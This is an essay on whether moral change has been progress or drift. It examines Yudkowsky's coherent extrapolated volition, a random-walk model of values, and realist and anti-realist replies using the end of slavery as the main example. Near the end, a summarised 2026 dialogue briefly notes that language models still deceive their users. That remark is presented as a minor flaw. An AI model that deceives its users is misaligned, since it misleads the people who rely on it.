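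If people's wishes do not cohere at all, the AI should conclude that humanity wants nothing in this sense, rather than force the wishes to cohere, and the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that they would cohere. He wrote that hatreds between peoples cancel out, while the love that Gandhi and Martin Luther King had for everyone adds up, like the light waves in a laser. This is an analogy, not evidence. An early response, *SIAI CV critique*, predicted that the wishes would probably not converge.

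The proposal assumes that past moral change was progress, which the July post later questioned. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asserts that moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and asks whether people of the near future might see us as barbarians. He says the AI should extrapolate far enough to find the present practices that will one day horrify people as slavery does now. But if past moral change was only drift, it gives no reason to expect extrapolated people to get closer to anything, and their horror at our practices would show only that they had become different from us.

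When a reader asked whether CEV would extend historical trends, Yudkowsky said that he instead had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would estimate what a person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty. In 1750, it would have estimated what the colonizers and the colonized would want if they understood more, whereas extending the trends of the time would have predicted more colonies.

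So CEV could work even if all of moral history were drift. Conquests and epidemics might have changed people's values for millennia, even though careful thought would have led people to agree if they had had time for it. A steady historical trend would not show that CEV works, either. History is evidence about CEV only to the extent that people changed their values because of knowledge and argument, which is hard to establish for any period before opinion surveys.

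### The Archimedes test

In August 2008 one of Yudkowsky's readers said he would extrapolate the wishes of only a small group, perhaps a thousand to a million people, whose outlook was fairly close to his own. Yudkowsky thought this far too confident. He replied that a good strategy must be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse could have carried it out. Archimedes might have believed that the fate of humanity depended on whether Syracuse or Rome prevailed. Yudkowsky asked whether the reader could name any philosophical differences between the two cities without looking them up.

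The test rules out any plan that makes the builder's current opinions permanent, since a list of principles written in Archimedes' Syracuse would presumably have allowed slavery. CEV passes only if Archimedes' contemporaries, with more knowledge and more thought, would have reached acceptable conclusions. Another LessWrong reader later objected that this seems to assume that moral change since then has been mostly progress, and asked for evidence other than modern people's approval of their own values. Strictly, the test requires only that the ancients would have reasoned their way to something good, whatever happened afterward. But someone has to judge whether the result is good, and if the judges are modern people, the July objection applies again.

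One respondent argued that people use many of the same mental abilities for moral questions as for factual ones, and that their factual answers have improved enormously. He added that modern values are more consistent and rest on better information. This argument is weak because experiments expose factual errors, while moral errors have no comparable check. A second respondent saw much drift in evolution, in the fortunes of the cultures that train children, and in the history of moral philosophy. A third answered that progress mixed with drift is still a net improvement, unless the starting point is special. The second respondent said others worried that drift could eventually reverse a person's goals completely.

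A small extension of the random-walk model helps to sort out these claims. Suppose that in each decade a value closes a fraction k of its gap g to the standard, and then takes a chance step ε of typical size s:

gₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · gₜ + ε

The typical gap settles at s / √(1 − (1 − k)²). If s is 0.1 and k is 0.02, the gap is about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. Wherever a value starts, its gap tends toward this size, so it tends to improve if it starts further from the standard and get worse if it starts closer. As long as k is above zero, chance steps cannot make the gap grow without limit. A steady push can do more damage than chance steps of the same size. With the same k, a constant push of only 0.01 per decade away from the standard would, by itself, eventually hold the value 0.5 away from it. Nobody has measured k for any moral value, and it may be zero.

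### Whether reflection converges

The model also assumes a single standard for reflection to approach. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would value it after some process of idealization. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and cannot explain to the present Joe why this is good. He says the patterns are probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather have puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe calls this preference a ridiculous mistake. It is unclear what would make either of them right.

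The natural reply is that it depends on whether a good process produced galaxy Joe. But nobody can pick the process that gives the right answer, because on this view the process is what makes an answer right. People's present wishes could decide how to idealize them, as they partly do in CEV, which appeals to the people we wish we were. But those wishes conflict too, and letting them decide would put them beyond correction. Asking how people would choose to be idealized after idealization is circular, and almost any process can pass that test. Somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips may well say the brainwashing helped them see the truth. Even the order in which a person reads books might affect what they end up valuing.

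If Carlsmith is correct, the word "right" may not pick out a single computation, even for one person. A change in values could then bring someone closer to some of their possible endpoints and further from others, with no fact about whether it was progress overall. Some moral questions could still have determinate answers. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to making helium or eating bricks. It seems similarly unlikely that many people would, after reflection, endorse burning cats again. Yudkowsky had allowed for several stable endpoints in 2004, and was content with that as long as the result was a good place to live.

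Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organization that studies the long-term future, is more pessimistic. It treats past moral progress as weak evidence that people will converge on the right values, partly for much the same reason Subhan gives. Liberal values might have spread because particular countries won wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would ensure further progress. Past reforms also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens cannot do.

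The essay describes moral reflection as a partly random walk. People who start at the same spot and walk ten meters are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles they may end up far apart. Similarly, people may agree now only because nobody has reflected very much.

Even a weak pull toward a common point would keep the walkers within a limited distance of each other, so the picture does not show that reflection would scatter people. Forethought's better argument is that reflection leaves many choices open. Two people could both become convinced that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant. If no moral facts settle such questions, Forethought sees little reason for different people to settle them the same way.

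However, its standard is very demanding, because it requires people to agree closely enough to achieve most of the value that the future could hold. CEV requires less agreement, because it acts only where extrapolated wishes agree. The claim that abolishing slavery was progress requires less still. It could be true even if people remained divided after reflection about pleasure, population size and much else, as long as nearly all of them, including former slaveholders, came to the same view of slavery.

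## How realists and anti-realists replied

Readers of the July post offered their own answers in the comments. Few called themselves realists or anti-realists, but their replies divide fairly well along that line. Philosophers have worked on the same problem independently of the post, often using the same main example, the end of slavery.

### Naming a standard

One reader, who thought Yudkowsky was overlooking something basic, argued that direction makes sense in physics because physical properties exist and in logic because mathematical facts exist, so direction in values must require objective values. But people can measure a direction in anything that varies, including the length of hemlines. The worldwide polls on moral norms show a direction in opinion whether or not there are moral facts behind it. The argument works better for progress, because a change can only be an improvement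 by some standard.

Several readers proposed a definition. Wiseman grounded morality in happiness, and Yudkowsky asked about universal bliss from brain stimulation. In the comments on *Whither Moral Progress?*, Wiseman answered that it would be enormous progress compared with the present, so long as the bliss lasted, nobody else suffered for it and each person had chosen it. The last condition is inconsistent with the definition, because if morality were only about happiness, it wouldn't matter in itself whether anyone had chosen to be happy.

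Yudkowsky asked Tim Tyler a similar question about universal cooperation. Tyler said it would be progress because it would be better than today's fighting and deceit. That is a moral judgment about cooperation, and it has exceptions. Captains, financiers and planters, for example, cooperated closely to run the Atlantic slave trade.

Yvain suggested that a moral person tries to maximize utility for everyone, so ending slavery would be progress if it helped the slaves more than it hurt their owners. Yvain acknowledged that slavery's defenders could have claimed the opposite, and that modern people may be skewing the calculation to look good, but thought one could equally say that progress means calculating correctly. Nick objected that Yvain was using "utility" to mean both happiness and whatever people should maximize. More happiness may or may not be better, and although more of whatever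 people should maximize is better by definition, that doesn't establish what they should maximize.

### Did injustice help to end slavery?

Paul Gowder noted that Aristotle thought some people were naturally suited to slavery, and asked why learning that this is false doesn't count as moral progress. When Nick objected that values had changed too, Gowder imagined a society that still believes some fact about a person could justify enslaving them, but discovers that the fact is true of nobody. That society would free its slaves without changing its values, and Gowder thought it would be odd to deny that this was moral progress in some sense. Gowder also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate moral change from factual change. For example, when Christians stopped reading the Bible as a defense of slavery, their morals may have changed, or they may have become better readers.

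He also recommended *The arc of the moral universe* (1997), an article by the political philosopher Joshua Cohen that began as a paper for a 1986 symposium on moral realism. Cohen argues that slavery's injustice helped to bring about its end. A review, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, summarizes the argument. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same conflict led slaves to resist despite severe consequences and other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds, and both kinds of opposition weakened the institution.

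If this generalizes, moral history has a tendency that doesn't depend on the values of whoever is looking back. The victims of unjust institutions have reasons to fight them, which should make those institutions less stable than just ones.

An anti-realist can accept nearly all of this. The slaves' suffering and desire for freedom explain why they resisted, and it is unclear what injustice adds as a further cause. A defender of Cohen can answer that the injustice consists in slavery's conflict with the slaves' interests. If so, injustice did help to end slavery, but the history of resistance doesn't establish the moral claim that such a conflict is unjust.

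The timing of abolition is also a problem for Cohen's argument. Roman slaves had the same interests as slaves in 1800, and they revolted too, but Rome did not abolish slavery. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition at Columbia, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the way slavery became unacceptable suggests moral progress is far from inevitable. Cohen can accept this, since he claims only that injustice was part of the cause of slavery's end. But a partial cause that operated for thousands of years without ending slavery gives little assurance of future moral progress.

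### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer makes a broader case for realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that the world has been moving for a very long time toward liberalism, by which he means an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Slavery, once widely accepted, is illegal everywhere.

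He argues that this does not look like a random walk, because the changes on separate issues all fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.

Huemer then tries to rule out other causes. He argues that natural selection does not explain the spread of liberal values. If it had always favored them, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If it never favored them, it did not cause their spread. If it began to favor them recently, attitudes have still changed much too fast, since American racists did not start having fewer children than other people in the 1960s. Industry might have made slavery unprofitable, but Huemer thinks it would be a great coincidence if other causes promoted votes for women, democracy and peace at the same time. He also does not think that wealth and security make people liberal, because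 the aristocrats of the past had both and oppressed everyone else.

The biological part of this is convincing, but the economic part is less so, because one cause can have many effects. Robin Brandt, a reader of the July post, thought technology was such a cause because it makes resources plentiful, makes specialists depend on one another, and keeps records that expose cheats. Another reader, Michael, suggested that people had always had qualms about slavery but considered it impractical to give up. On this view, they abolished it as a kind of luxury when they felt rich, found that this made them richer still, and took this as proof that they had been right. The theory that arguments about harm and fairness persuade more people than other arguments would also explain why so many opinions moved together.

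Conquest and diplomacy account for some of the geographical spread. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to give up the slave trade, so not all of those states discovered independently that it was wrong.

Huemer supports his own explanation, that liberalism is correct, by comparing ethics with science. Early societies had very different accounts of how the earth formed, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree on one. He adds that liberal beliefs do not look like products of bias, because believing in the equality of all people goes against the preference for one's own group that both genes and culture encourage.

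The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), objects that people could reason, and influential people argued against bias, long before the liberal trend began, so something else must explain why it came so late. He favors a theory that the medieval church's rules on marriage broke up large kin groups, which made people more individualistic and more willing to trust strangers. Huemer could fairly answer that modern science is just as recent and still discovers facts. But scientists can point to successful predictions as well as agreement, while Huemer relies mostly on agreement. That agreement is also incomplete, given how far national values have diverged since 1981.

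Sauer also denies that there is any convergence to explain, because he thinks people have always agreed on fundamental values. This seems to overlook convergence on whom those values apply to. A slaveholder and an abolitionist might both have valued fairness but disagreed about whether it covered slaves, and that disagreement has largely disappeared.

### Progress as an illusion

Other readers of the post thought there was no progress to explain. TGGP wrote that people will always consider their own beliefs more moral than those of predecessors who disagreed, and that believers in moral progress are "adherents of a religion". The "always" is doubtful, since people have long complained of moral decline. Sauer cites Assyrians who grumbled about the young some 4,000 years ago. Perhaps older people were comparing the young with the values of their own youth. One reader suggested that belief in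 progress is common today because young people have more economic and political power than they used to, and so dominate public debate. If so, whether a society sees progress or decline may depend partly on which generation dominates the debate.

A reader called poke described moral progress as "the heroic story we tell of social change" and doubted that moral deliberation causes the changes. Polling evidence from recent decades counts against this doubt, since the balance of arguments on an issue predicted how opinion would move. Poke also warned that outsiders overestimate how much a culture's practices harm the people in it, because people's expectations adjust. That warning is useful for some customs, but it is much less persuasive about slavery, because so many slaves risked their lives to escape.

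Dynamically Linked, another reader, thought technology had produced only the appearance of progress. People had adjusted their moral perceptions to each new technology, and the adjustments had so far gone in roughly the same direction. Future technologies could reverse that direction, and slavery might return if someone invented perfect mind control. This example is a serious problem for Cohen's argument because slaves under perfect mind control would not resist. Slavery would lose one of the weaknesses that helped to end it, but would presumably be no more just.

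### Better information and greater consistency

Some readers defended the idea of moral progress without relying on moral facts. When LessWrong's readers discussed the post again in July 2012, one said that progress comes from people learning more about the consequences of their actions and getting better at abstract reasoning, which leads them to notice when they are treating similar cases differently. This reader thought our ancestors would generally accept both kinds of correction, since they too cared about consequences and consistency. The 2008 suggestion that people now have fewer circular preferences is another account of progress that doesn't rely on moral facts.

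A later exchange in the original thread shows the limits of consistency as a test of moral progress. A reader imagined a society that values bodily autonomy but often kills women for their organs, which it gives to men and children. A public intellectual points out the contradiction on television, and the killing stops. The reader asked whether this would be moral progress. Somebody replied with a second society that behaves the same way until someone points out the contradiction, then announces that it values bodily autonomy "for non-women" and goes on killing. Both societies have become more consistent. The first reader conceded that calling only one of them progress would take an objective basis for morality, and did not offer one.

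Consistency requires somewhat more of people once they give reasons for their rules. If the second society protects men's bodies because men feel pain and have plans for their lives, it has to explain why this doesn't count for women, who feel pain and have plans too. But it can refuse to give reasons, or insist that only male pain matters, which is monstrous but not contradictory.

Peter Singer, the philosopher of the expanding circle, had a similar difficulty. Frauke Albersmeier (2022) recounts in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that Singer rejected an objective moral reality in 1981, but held that any rational being can come to see that its own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others. Huemer later objected that someone can care about everyone in their own tribe and nobody outside it without making a logical error. By then Singer had changed his mind and accepted,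 in the 2011 edition of his book, that there are objective moral truths.

### Progress without moral facts

Jesse Prinz, whom Albersmeier discusses, has a more elaborate anti-realist account, in which moral judgments are true only relative to people's emotional dispositions. He concedes that judging the past by present values yields progress only in an "empty" sense, because people naturally prefer the values they have. But he thinks people can use standards from outside morality, such as consistency, stability and agreement with the facts, to ask whether other values might be better than their own. The society that excludes women could be consistent and stable, and perhaps its values could agree with the facts too.

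Philip Kitcher argues that people invented moral rules to deal with "altruism failures", in which someone who is normally considerate toward another member of the group fails to be so, and the group's life suffers. In his account, moral progress means that the rules deal with these failures better, much as a tool improves. He defines moral truth in terms of progress instead of using truth to explain progress. By his definition, a moral claim is true if it belongs to the rules that people would keep as they went on improving them.

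This standard does not depend on present opinion, because a society can be wrong about how well its rules work. But it fixes the purpose of morality in advance, which Buchanan and Powell warn against. They point out that concern for animals is hard to explain as a repair to cooperation within human groups. Albersmeier agrees that an account of moral progress should leave room for people to revise their moral aims.

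Sauer, also an anti-realist, is more interested in the mechanism. Each generation copies its moral code from the last, with some changes, many of them random. But people prefer to imitate, join or move to societies that treat them better, and Sauer argues that this biases moral change toward improvement. His example is medieval Magdeburg, whose law stopped holding fathers responsible for murders committed by their sons. More than 80 other cities copied the town's laws and institutions. If he were wrong, he says, history should be a more or less patternless drift between improvement, stagnation and decline.

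The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on who gets to choose. Jamaica and South Carolina modeled their slave codes on that of Barbados, because slavery made planters rich and the slaves could not leave. Cultural copying favors whatever attracts the people with the power to copy, who may profit from injustice.

Sauer uses a comparison to games to answer the charge that he is judging the past by present standards. If chess players woke up as poker players, they would have no good reason to call chess inferior. But suppose some of them had found chess unsatisfactory and changed one rule after another, and most people were happier with each change. The later game would then have grown out of complaints about the earlier one. This is a good reply where history went that way, but it doesn't help with changes brought about by conquest, and someone still has to decide whose complaints count.

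### Careful philosophy and the natural abstraction of Good

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about metaethics on LessWrong, is much more skeptical than Sauer that past moral changes were progress. He thinks the only true form of moral progress is careful philosophical reasoning about what our values should be and where our present moral beliefs are wrong. He asks how we can know that a change was for the better if it came about in any other way. He suspects that most moral change comes from competition for status, which amplifies random aspects of human values.

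A critic replied that moral questions are too vague to have answers. The question of how many people live in Sweden is also vague, since nobody has defined Sweden's borders down to the atom, but people could agree on a definition and then count. With moral questions, people would first have to define "should", then justify that definition, and so on until someone made an arbitrary choice. The critic thinks progress is possible only on questions where people who disagree in good faith reliably come to agree. Wei Dai answered that this may be right, but that finding out would itself take careful philosophy.

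His answer is reasonable, but his criterion has another weakness. Aristotle reasoned about ethics as carefully as anyone of his time, yet he defended slavery. Philosophers therefore need a way to tell good moral reasoning from merely careful reasoning, and they cannot do this by checking whether it leads to modern conclusions.

*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) records a debate between two writers on AI about whether such reasoning has an endpoint. A natural abstraction is, roughly, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it captures something real. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, believes that goodness is one, and that recent language models have grasped it rather than merely reflecting human values. He admits that the models still deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and still makes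 mistakes in exams. Gabriel, who runs projects to slow AI development, believes that neither humans nor language models have discovered any such abstraction, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations.

Davidad suggested that morality might resemble the calculation of integrals, where aliens would probably have much the same methods as we do. Gabriel said that we would then expect an agreed definition of morality and classes of solved moral problems. Davidad pointed to the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare, and noted that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. Gabriel replied that these rights are full of qualifications, which suggests that people don't really understand them. Davidad also gave abortion in the first few weeks almost no moral weight, and Gabriel objected to counting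 it so low.

Gabriel has the stronger argument so far. Davidad regained his confidence partly through long conversations with language models, and he recognizes that this will make some people suspicious. The models learned from human writing, much of it recent, so one would expect them to share many modern values whether those values are correct or have only drifted. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will dissolve by 2032. Even if it does, people would need to know that better arguments had led them to agree, and not just the habit of consulting the same models.

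### How people could know

A realist must explain how people detect moral truths. Huemer answers that they do so by rational intuition, in whatever way they come to know mathematics. In July 2008, Dynamically Linked had argued against such views that game theory, evolution and the spread of ideas already explain why murder seems wrong to us, so its seeming wrong is no evidence of a separate moral reality. In the same way, a photograph of a ghost stops being evidence of ghosts once we learn that it is a double exposure. A reader called Constant pointed out that the explanations might depend on moral truth. Dynamically Linked thought they depended only on mathematics and the environment humans evolved in, and added that if moral truths were mathematical, mathematicians would be proving theorems about them.

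In his historical argument, Huemer tries to meet this difficulty by looking for moral beliefs that biology and culture can't explain. Every plausible explanation of the liberal trend that doesn't involve moral truth therefore weakens his argument. Albersmeier describes a different argument by another realist, David Enoch, who holds that people who deliberate are trying to find the best decision, and that they can't do so while believing there are no objective reasons to find. At most, this justifies believing that moral truths exist, but it doesn't show that people today are closer to them than people were in 1700.

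Anti-realists don't need to explain how people detect mind-independent moral truths, but they need a standard that is more than present opinion. For slavery, they can appeal to the slaves, who objected to it at the time, so the judgment that they were better off free doesn't rest only on modern values. But slave owners often disagreed, and an anti-realist who gives the slaves' judgment as much weight as the owners' is already assuming that the two groups were equals. Equality is one of the values whose spread the anti-realist wants to call progress.
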